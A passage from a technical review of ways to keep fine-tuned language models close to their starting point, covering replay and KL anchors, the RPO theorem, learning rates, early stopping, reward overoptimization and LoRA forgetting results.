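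*Forgetting in Language Models* provides the clearest test of whose text to replay. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Llama's training data are not public, so for replay they used either text that Llama had generated or the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. A likelihood term on OLMo 3's data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay, but a forward-KL penalty on the same data almost eliminated forgetting.

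The identity explains the difference. The likelihood term trains the model to predict what the OLMo 3 team wrote next, while the KL penalty trains it to keep its own predictions about that text. Someone else's text can therefore supply the prompts for a KL penalty even if training on it with a likelihood term doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. However, the penalty isn't reference-free, because it needs the frozen model's predictions.

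On text that Llama generated itself, the two terms have the same gradient on average, but the likelihood term's gradient is noisier because it uses one sampled token at each position instead of the full distribution. The paper attributes the remaining gap in performance to this noise and to small batches. In a separate test, a 205-million-parameter model was pretrained on general web pages and then trained on mathematical text. Likelihood replay performed only slightly worse than the KL penalty when both used λ = 10.

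Such text is fairly easy to generate. When the team gave Llama only the marker that opens a document, it wrote scientific abstracts, stories and code resembling pretraining data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) recovers instructions in a similar way. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, collects 100,000 continuations as instructions, and has models write several responses to each. It then keeps only high-quality responses, so the result is again a selected sample. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes further training of the open model Nemotron 3 Super, combines part of that model's original post-training data with new text from the unmodified model. The developers point out that they can steer the generated text towards the abilities they want to keep, such as chat and reasoning.

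Replay doesn't always slow learning. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Kotha and Liang found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) that replaying generic pretraining data also improved results on the target task, and that doing so in mid-training increased data efficiency by a factor of up to 2.06.

But a model needs spare capacity to learn something new while its old predictions stay fixed. *Forgetting in Language Models* compares 6-million-parameter models pretrained on different amounts of English before being trained on Spanish. With 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, a model under a KL penalty improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. With 17,000 tokens per parameter, every improvement in Spanish made the model worse at English, and under a strong penalty it never reached the target for Spanish. Developers now often train small models on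 far more data than is compute-optimal, so this trade-off could affect models in ordinary use, although those are much larger than the models in the experiment.

### The adversarial-regulariser theorem

The strongest theoretical claim for likelihood terms comes from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF: Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a game in which one player chooses a policy. An adversary then chooses a reward model that fits the preference data well but makes the policy look as poor as possible compared with a baseline policy. A policy that does well in this game can't depend on rewards that the data don't support.

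The policy's payoff in the game includes a KL penalty towards π_ref. This gives the best policy for any reward model in closed form, as in the derivation of DPO, and the game reduces to a single loss:

loss = DPO loss + η · β · E[−log π(y)], with y drawn from the baseline policy

Here η sets how much the adversary cares about lowering the policy's reward. The resulting method is Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Its guarantee depends on four premises:

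1. Human preferences follow the sigmoid model described earlier, with a true reward between 0 and R, and the set of candidate reward models includes the true one.
2. The preference data cover the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. A coefficient C measures how large a candidate's error can be when it compares this policy with the baseline, relative to its typical error on pairs in the dataset, and C has to be finite. The data needn't cover every other policy.
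3. The set of candidate reward models is compact and close enough to convex that the two players can swap turns without changing the result. Linear reward models can satisfy this, but the rewards that a fixed neural network can express generally don't form a convex set.
4. Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

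[ √6 · (1 + eᴿ)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(comparison policy ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√N)

where N is the number of preference pairs and ι grows with the complexity of the set of reward models and with the required confidence.

The shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, and this rate is the important part of the result. The constants are large. If we ignore the KL term and the complexity of the reward models, the shortfall is at most 0.12 with R = 1, C = 1, 95% confidence and 60,000 pairs, which is informative. With R = 5, the same formula gives 193, which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 5.

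The theorem doesn't cover the reference-free losses, because RPO's loss keeps π_ref inside its DPO term and the proof uses the KL penalty to obtain that loss. The theorem prescribes values of η and β that each shrink as 1/√N, so the weight on the likelihood term falls as 1/N. This decrease makes sense if the term corrects for an uncertain reward, because the correction matters less as data accumulate, but there would be no reason for it if the term were meant to preserve the starting model.

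A toy example from Liu and colleagues shows that a high reward and closeness to the start are different goals. The reference gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, so it allows a policy that splits its answers evenly between a and c. With a likelihood term on a, the only solution is to answer a every time. That policy is the best by true reward, but its forward KL is infinite because it never gives b or c, which together made up 55% of the reference's responses.

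The guarantee doesn't cover any ability or value that the true reward doesn't measure on the training prompts. One corollary extends it to new prompts, but multiplies the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in the new setting to its frequency in training. If a kind of request is 100 times as common in use as in training, the bound becomes 100 times looser. To check that this ratio is bounded for two chat benchmarks, Liu and colleagues plotted embeddings of the prompts along the two main directions out of 1,536, which would miss most differences between prompts. Even where the ratio is bounded, the corollary covers only the true reward.

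The RPO experiments are encouraging but are a weak test of retention. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the GSM8K score was 45.4 before preference training, 45.3 after DPO and 49.9 after RPO. DPO barely lowered the mathematics score, so there was no forgetting for the anchor to prevent.

### Mathematics scores with and without anchors

In 2024, Meng and colleagues also ran their GSM8K test on the four anchored losses, and the scores are the evidence that people most often cite for anchors. The table repeats the earlier scores for DPO and SimPO for comparison:

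| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | RRHF | SLiC-HF | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 4.8 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 37.8 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 44.3 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO and SimPO each lowered the score by at least 18 points, while the anchored losses lowered it by no more than about 4. The model's MMLU score stayed within 1.5 points of the original under every loss, so testing general knowledge alone would not have revealed the difference.

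The source of the data may explain part of the pattern. The two Instruct models trained on their own responses, with the best of five chosen for each prompt, so the anchor text came from the starting model after mild selection. All eight anchored runs on these models lost between 0.8 and 4.1 points. The other two models trained on responses written by various other models, and their changes ranged from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 14. We would expect this difference from the identity, although the Instruct models were also stronger to begin with. Training on a model's own samples was not enough by itself to prevent a large loss, since SimPO used the same responses and still lost 18 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

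RRHF's fall from 28.1 to 4.8 on Mistral-7B is harder to explain, because CPO and ORPO put their likelihood terms on the same chosen responses and improved the score. Meng and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 10 for RRHF's anchor but don't report which one they used, so the anchor may have been weak. The result at least shows that an anchor in the loss doesn't ensure that a model keeps its skills.

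A more serious objection is that the anchored models also learned less, and a model that barely changes will forget little, whatever the cause. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 44.7% with SimPO, but only to 26.9–31.3% with the anchored losses. When the team repeated the training with a better judge of responses, CPO had a win rate of 34.1% and a GSM8K score of 67.8. KTO, a loss with a reference policy and no likelihood term, had the same win rate and a GSM8K score of 66.4.

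The team also tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, and they suspect that the chat templates in the mathematics test didn't match those in training. In their cleanest comparison, they add a likelihood term to SimPO itself, using the data from the better judge.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68.7 | 26.0% |
| SimPO | 55.7 | 53.7% |
| SimPO with a likelihood term | 64.1 | 41.4% |

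The anchor recovered about two-thirds of the loss in mathematics but removed nearly half of the gain in chat. Halving SimPO's learning rate without an anchor lowered the win rate to 44.6% and kept the score on a zero-shot version of GSM8K within 1.5 points of the original. The two tests differ in format, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the anchor doesn't look like the better choice in this case. On Gemma-2-9B, SimPO without an anchor caused no loss in mathematics.

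Taken with the later Verilog experiment, these results support anchors on the model's own text much more than likelihood terms in general.

### How far an anchor's protection extends

An anchor limits how much less probable its text can become. If the text consists of unselected samples from the starting model, this bounds the forward KL. With any other text, it limits only how far the model moves away from the distribution that text came from.

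The bound applies to the prompts in the anchor data, which the developer chooses. This is an advantage over a KL penalty on new-task prompts, because the anchor data can include old tasks or documents that the model writes without a prompt. In the toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 2-million-parameter model learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Before each new task, the team sampled examples of the earlier tasks from the current model to use as anchor data, and the model forgot none of those tasks.

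Longer training doesn't loosen the bound in principle, because the text stays fixed, but a model can memorise a small set of samples. The anchor loss then keeps falling while the true forward KL rises, which we can detect by measuring forward KL on fresh samples from the starting model. Samples from the starting model can also be reused across several training stages, whereas a penalty whose reference changes at each stage lets the model drift further every time.

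Pinsker's inequality again provides the link to capabilities, and it is as loose here as for an explicit penalty. Rare behaviour is less secure because the anchor may contain no example of it. A response that the starting model gives once in 10,000 times has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Developers who want to preserve refusals therefore often add safety examples to the mixture. Forward KL also does little to prevent new behaviour. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, and scales everything else down to make room, the forward KL is only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.08 nats for the reverse KL.

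## Learning rate, number of epochs and early stopping

A developer can also limit how far the weights move from the starting model without adding an anchor term to the loss, by using a small learning rate, making few passes over the data (epochs) or stopping early. The resulting limit on the weights is easy to calculate and needs no reference policy, but nobody knows how to turn it into a useful limit on how much the model's outputs change.

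### The path-length bound

At step t, training changes the weights θ by the learning rate η_t times an update u_t, which the optimiser computes from the gradient. The total movement can't exceed the sum of the individual movements:

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ η_1 · ‖u_1‖ + … + η_T · ‖u_T‖

This bound holds for any loss and any data, but it is useful only if the updates have a limited size. In plain gradient descent the update is the gradient, which can be arbitrarily large unless the developer clips it. Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A steady gradient then produces an update of size 1, whatever the gradient's size, and a noisy gradient produces a smaller update. If we assume that no update exceeds 1 and ignore weight decay, no weight can move further than the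 sum of the learning rates over all steps.

Meng and colleagues trained SimPO with peak learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, depending on the model. They tried one to three epochs and settled on one. With about 61,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, an epoch takes roughly 480 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ throughout, the limits for an 8-billion-parameter model are:

- for each weight, 480 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴
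- for all the weights together, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ × √(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 43 in L2 distance.

Weights in models of this size are typically around 0.01 to 0.02, so each can change by a few per cent at most. The learning rate rises to its peak and then decays, so the true sum is about half as large.

The assumption that Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step can fail. With the usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, a weight that has had no gradient for thousands of steps and then receives a single large one moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate. The worst case, from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is about 7.3 times the learning rate and requires a gradient that grows by 11% at every step. Allowing for the worst case at every step raises the limit to 3.5 × 10⁻³ per weight and about 310 overall. Real runs usually move much less than either limit because the updates from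 different batches partly cancel. If every update moved each weight by exactly the learning rate but with a random sign, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and 480 steps would move the model by about 2 instead of 43.

### From weights to outputs

To bound how much the outputs can change, we need a constant G, the fastest rate at which any response's log-probability can change as the weights move. No response's log-probability can then change by more than G times the distance the weights move, and the KL divergence between the starting and trained models can't exceed that amount in either direction.

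With G = 1, the SimPO-like run could diverge by up to 43 nats, a limit that rules out almost nothing. G would have to be below 0.0005 to meet the earlier threshold of 0.02 nats, which keeps every 0-to-1 score within 0.1 of its starting value. In the two-weight model, a movement of only 0.05 nearly eliminated response A.

Measuring the gradient on some prompts at the starting weights gives a lower bound on G, since G has to bound the gradient for every prompt, every response and every setting of the weights that training might reach. Multiplying the sensitivities of successive layers gives a theoretical upper bound. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the product is about 4 billion.

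Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove a bound of this kind for a single step:

rise in old-task loss ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

Here L is the loss on the current batch of new data. The derivation requires bounded inputs and weights and smooth activation functions, which together limit how quickly any log-probability can change. A Taylor expansion then bounds the change in log-probability on an old example in terms of η times the size of the gradient on the new batch. That gradient depends on the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by a multiple of √L.

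The theorem shows that C₁ and C₂ exist but gives no values for them, so it can't guarantee a limit on forgetting in any particular run. It also covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments use a variant of Adam, whose updates don't shrink in proportion to the gradient. It still suggests that the early steps, when the new data are least familiar, may cause the most forgetting, because at a fixed learning rate a batch with a loss of 4 has twice the leading term of a batch with a loss of 1. Prashant and colleagues therefore make the learning rate proportional to 1/√L, up to a ceiling. This keeps the leading term constant, but the bound on total forgetting still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

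### Experiments on the learning rate

The experimental case for small learning rates is much stronger than the theoretical one. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two specialised datasets, MedCalc (medical calculations) and ESCI (online shopping). A smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general capabilities, though it did not eliminate it in every case, and performance in the new domain was comparable. Larger learning rates were also acceptable when the training examples contained only the final label.

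In a larger sweep, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on each of three tasks, with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They measured the average change over nine kinds of capability the model had before fine-tuning. The table compares three ways of choosing a combination, with figures in percentage points.

| New task | Largest gain on the task | Best sum of gain and retention | Largest gain if earlier capabilities may fall by 2 |
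|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +36.8, earlier capabilities −8.5 | +34.6, earlier capabilities −1.4 | +34.6 |
| Tool use | +28.5, earlier capabilities −2.7 | The same run | +25.1 |
| Bar exam questions | +23.3, earlier capabilities −9.9 | The same run | +7.3 |

On chemistry, a smaller learning rate lowered the new-task score by 2.2 points but preserved 7.1 points of old skill. Tuning only for the new task would have missed this, because learning rates with nearly the same score on that task differed greatly in how much the model forgot. On the bar exam questions, however, no setting let the model learn much without forgetting. A small learning rate therefore makes forgetting avoidable on some tasks but leaves a severe trade-off on others. The main findings also held for a larger, 14-billion-parameter model.

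The sweep also casts doubt on some earlier comparisons. The worst case of forgetting after SFT in *Retaining by Doing* came from training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. Joshi and colleagues found another SFT setting under which the model learned more than in their reproduction of that baseline and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. When a comparison tries a method at only one learning rate, the result depends partly on that learning rate.

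Prashant and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained models on facts about invented authors and measured the average change on four general benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
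| SFT, loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Training with the small learning rate protected the benchmark scores, but the model learned only about half as much, probably because of the data. Lin and colleagues report that models already assigned high probability to most tokens in their training examples, so small updates were enough. An invented author's name or birthplace is hard for the model to predict, so learning it requires a larger change.

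The loss-adaptive schedule may avoid this trade-off, but the comparison is biased in its favour. For each baseline method, the team reported the checkpoint with the best score on the new task. On chemistry, Joshi and colleagues found that this way of selecting checkpoints caused most of the forgetting. A learning rate between the two in the table might also have done much better than either. Clipping gradients more tightly was not a good substitute for the schedule, because thresholds low enough to reduce forgetting substantially also substantially harmed performance on the new task.

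### Why large steps do more damage

The harm from fine-tuning appears to depend on the size of the steps as well as the total length of the path. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on a dialogue dataset at a range of learning rates, each held constant after a warm-up. When two runs had reached the same loss on the new data, the one with the higher learning rate scored lower on six general tasks, and its internal activations had rotated further from those of the starting model. Even the runs with the lowest learning rates lost some general ability.

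Their explanation is that as a single step gets longer, the rotation of the activations grows roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. Suppose that a step of size s lowers the loss by 2s − s² and rotates the activations by s. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, which is 0.53 units of rotation per unit of loss. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 1, which is 1 unit of rotation per unit of loss. It takes more small steps to reach the same loss, but the total rotation is smaller.

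The damage also depends on the starting model. Rofin and colleagues link forgetting to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights. When developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, the model becomes sharper and forgets more during later fine-tuning. A fine-tuning learning rate that is safe for an early checkpoint of a model may therefore harm a later one, although the path-length bound is the same for both.

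### Batch size and repeated epochs

The number of steps equals the number of epochs times the dataset size, divided by the batch size. Training the SimPO-like run for three epochs would raise the limit per weight to about 1.4 × 10⁻³ and the overall limit to 129. Halving the batch size would double both limits.

Joshi and colleagues found that, below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, training with smaller batches generally taught the new task as well or better, apparently without extra forgetting, even though it took more steps. A third epoch improved the new skill slightly, but less than a higher learning rate did. Severe forgetting, where it happened, began early in training, so they conclude that fewer epochs would not have prevented it. Rofin and colleagues similarly found that the differences between learning rates appeared within the first steps and then grew slowly.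 In SFT, then, the learning rate seems to matter considerably more than the choice between one epoch and three.

Preference training is more sensitive to how long it runs. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, DPO's win rate fell sharply between one epoch and four. Even a single epoch was too long for most of the DPO, IPO and hinge-loss runs that Rafailov and colleagues trained with a weak KL constraint. Those runs peaked a quarter of the way through the data, so a 480-step run stopped at the same point would end after about 120 steps.

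All three losses include a reference policy, so the lack of one didn't cause the early decline. The study didn't include SimPO, which may have a different best stopping point. Meng and colleagues chose one epoch because it gave the best results across the methods they compared. That is a reason to expect good chat performance, but it is only weak evidence about retention.

### Early stopping and ridge regression

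Early stopping has a precise theory in one simple case, linear regression. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising the squared distance of its weights from zero, with a penalty weight λ. If training starts from zero, stopping after time t has almost the same effect as a penalty with λ = 1/t. Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the same sum of learning rates as in the path-length bound. If training starts from other weights, the corresponding penalty is on the squared distance from those weights instead.

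Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the two methods along the independent directions in which the training inputs vary. Let s be the variance of the inputs along one direction. Each method moves the weights some fraction of the way from the start to the unpenalised solution:

- ridge regression: s/(s + λ)
- early stopping: 1 − e^(−ts)

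| t · s | Ridge regression with λ = 1/t | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% |

Both methods learn the directions with high variance almost completely and barely move in the others. Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for every stopping time and any set of inputs. The error has two parts. The part from not moving far enough is never larger under early stopping, because e^(−ts) is at most 1/(1 + ts). The part from fitting noise is at most 1.69 times as large, because it depends on the squares of the fractions in the table, which never differ by a factor of more than 1.30. When each method uses its best setting, the ratio of their average errors is between 1 and 1.22.

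The proof assumes infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent. Large networks are not linear in their weights, and Adam rescales each weight's update, so weights with small gradients can move as fast as the others. The result is therefore an analogy for language models, and it works best when training moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly.

The analogy is also sometimes overstated. Ridge regression penalises distance between weights, which is a poor predictor of forgetting in language models. In the same regression problem, a KL penalty on the training inputs would shrink the weights' movement by the same fraction in every direction in which those inputs vary. Early stopping instead barely restricts movement in the directions that the new data strongly determine, so it does little to protect an earlier task that depends on one of them.

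### Early stopping and true reward

For learned rewards, there is direct evidence that a KL penalty and early stopping can be interchangeable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, so that they could measure true reward cheaply. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements and optimised policies against the proxies. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. As training continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell according to

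gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

Gao and colleagues then repeated the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with KL penalties of various strengths. At any given KL distance from the starting policy, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward as the unpenalised one. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, which they call "akin to early stopping", and stopping an unpenalised run at that distance would have given the same gold reward.

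Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also measured only the true reward, so two policies at the same distance could still differ in what they had forgotten. The runs used an algorithm that limits each update, which slowed KL growth even without a penalty.

In one set of runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as the Fisher expansion predicts when the weights move steadily in one direction. Halving the length of such a run would cut its KL to about a quarter, so early stopping is an effective way to limit KL if the developer knows when to stop.

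Choosing when to stop is harder. Rafailov and colleagues applied the same formula to DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, replacing the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4. It fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The statistics that training already produces were much less informative. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of preference pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. A stopping point found on one model may therefore be wrong for a model of a different size.

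### A stopping rule with a proof

The gold-reward runs show that stopping only when the proxy reward levels off is too late. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this if the same proxy scores the answers. It can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but the scores still contain the proxy's errors.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall, if the developer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is. They describe an agent's behaviour as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. Behaviour and reward are then both vectors, and there is an angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the angle is zero, the two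 rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose that the angle is at most θ, and that the latest step of training changed the behaviour in a direction at angle φ from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further θ away on the other side, so the step is certain to have helped only if φ + θ is less than 90°. This is the same as requiring that cos φ exceeds sin θ. The rule is therefore to continue only while

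gain in proxy reward / distance moved in behaviour > sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector)

In the following example, the proxy vector has length 1, the true reward lies at 30° to it, and each step moves the behaviour by one unit.

| Step | Angle from the proxy | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 75° | 0.26 | −0.26 |

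Since sin 30° is 0.5, the rule permits the first two steps and rejects the third. A developer who watched only the proxy would see it still rising, take the third step, and lose about a fifth of the true reward gained so far. But if the developer believed the angle was 30° when it was actually 60°, the rule would allow the second step even though that step would lower the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their early-stopping rule avoids the fall by stopping cautiously, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. In many of these environments, optimising the proxy to the end would have done no harm.

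Nobody can apply the rule directly to a large language model, because the behaviour vector would need an entry for every token after every possible text. Finding the angle θ would also require knowing the true reward, or at least a reliable bound on the proxy's error. To extend the guarantee to old capabilities as well as the new task, a developer would have to include them in the true reward. The proxy doesn't measure those capabilities, so θ would be larger and the rule would stop training sooner.

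### How each limit answers the four questions

| | Learning rate | Number of epochs | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity it bounds | Movement of each weight per step, if Adam's updates are limited | Number of steps, and so the path length at a given learning rate | The same as epochs; in linear regression, it closely matches a penalty on weight distance |
| Inputs | Every prompt, but with an unknown effect on the output | The same | The same; a stopping test covers only the prompts it uses |
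| Long runs | The limit grows with every step | Fixed once the developer has chosen the number | Fixed once training stops, but another stage starts a new path |
| Capabilities and values | No usable bound; strong experimental effect on forgetting | No usable bound; weak effect in SFT, stronger in preference training | A proof for true reward only, if the angle is known |

The table covers limits that hold without further measurement. A later section describes experiments that tried lower learning rates and early stopping against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

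A developer who has kept the starting checkpoint can make early stopping much more informative by measuring the KL between it and later checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts, and rejecting any checkpoint above a chosen limit. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the change in any average score on those prompts, apart from sampling error. Unlike the reward-gain bound, this bound doesn't depend on how well training optimised the objective or how much reward it gained. This does require a reference policy, but only for occasional tests and not in the loss.

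A limit as low as 0.02 nats would be too strict for the new task's prompts, where raising accuracy from 50% to 80% requires at least 0.18 nats. It makes more sense on prompts from earlier tasks, where the developer wants the answers to stay the same.

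## Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the number of directions in which a model's weights can move but, unlike a small learning rate, doesn't limit how far they can move. Developers use LoRA mainly to save memory, though some researchers have suggested that it also keeps a model close enough to its starting point to replace a KL penalty.

### Two thin matrices

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which multiplies a vector of activations. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of these matrices. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin ones:

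W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that scales the update. If W₀ is 4096 by 4096 and r = 8, then A has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 8 columns of 4,096 numbers. Training has three steps:

1. The developer fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product is zero, so the model's outputs are exactly those of the starting model.
2. The optimiser updates A and B and leaves W₀ alone.
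3. The developer either keeps the trained adapter separate or merges it, which means adding the product to W₀ permanently.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix trains 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA with rank 8 trains 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

The rank limits how the adapter can change the matrix's output. A takes the dot product of an activation vector x with each of its 8 rows, and B uses the 8 results to weight its 8 columns, so the change in output is always a combination of those columns. If x is at right angles to all 8 rows of A, the adapter doesn't change the output. The matrix therefore acts exactly as before along 4,088 independent directions, but a real activation almost always has some component along the other 8.

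The rank doesn't limit the size of the change. Suppose we add a rank-one update BA to the matrix that computes the score of each token. A has a single row, and every activation has a dot product of 1 with it. B has a 1 for the token "Yes" and a 0 for every other token. Multiplying this update by 20 adds 20 to the score of "Yes" on every prompt, which multiplies its odds by 485 million. If "Yes" had a one-in-a-million chance before the update, it would then have a probability of 99.8%.

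The step-size bound from the previous section still applies to the entries of A and B. However, *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

### Retained scores on code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction tuning on questions and answers for up to 16 epochs. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the main matrices, and chose each method's learning rate from a sweep. The retained score is the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The new-task score comes from HumanEval, a set of programming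 problems, for code and from GSM8K for mathematics.

| Training | Rank | Retained, LoRA | Retained, full | New task, LoRA | New task, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.617 | 0.545 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 64 | 0.509 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.616 | 0.613 | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 256 | 0.567 | 0.559 | 0.634 | 0.642 |

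Each new-task score is the method's best, except the rank-64 score, which is from the fourth epoch. Some new-task scores therefore come from different checkpoints than the retained scores. LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code and about as much on mathematics. It learned less in every row, and lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less.

Biderman and colleagues also compared the methods at similar new-task scores, to check whether LoRA forgot less only because it learned less. In instruction tuning on code, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval (0.498 against 0.497) and still forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, didn't reduce forgetting in the same test. In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning also forgot more at any HumanEval score LoRA could reach. But in instruction tuning on mathematics, full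 fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

### Comparisons at equal learning

Later comparisons disagree about whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks until both methods had equivalent accuracy, and LoRA forgot less on all six. But *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports no difference when Qwen2.5-1.5B learned new facts. Across four sets of questions, the model learned 549 answers and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with a rank-16 adapter.

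Experiments that train on a sequence of tasks also give conflicting results. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a BERT model lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. LoRA forgot almost nothing, so it must have learned the tasks much less well. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter before starting the next, LoRA forgot faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks forgot fastest.

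The learning rate probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning over a grid of learning rates and included checkpoints from partway through each run. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Higher ranks also gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting than lower ones. When they kept only the best learning rate for the new task, as Biderman and colleagues had, they reproduced the earlier result.

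This doesn't fully overturn the 2024 finding. Liu, Wang and Zhang tested a 7-billion-parameter model only on the mathematics data, where Biderman and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. Their tests on code used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Joshi and colleagues list low-rank fine-tuning among the settings that still need a sweep like theirs.

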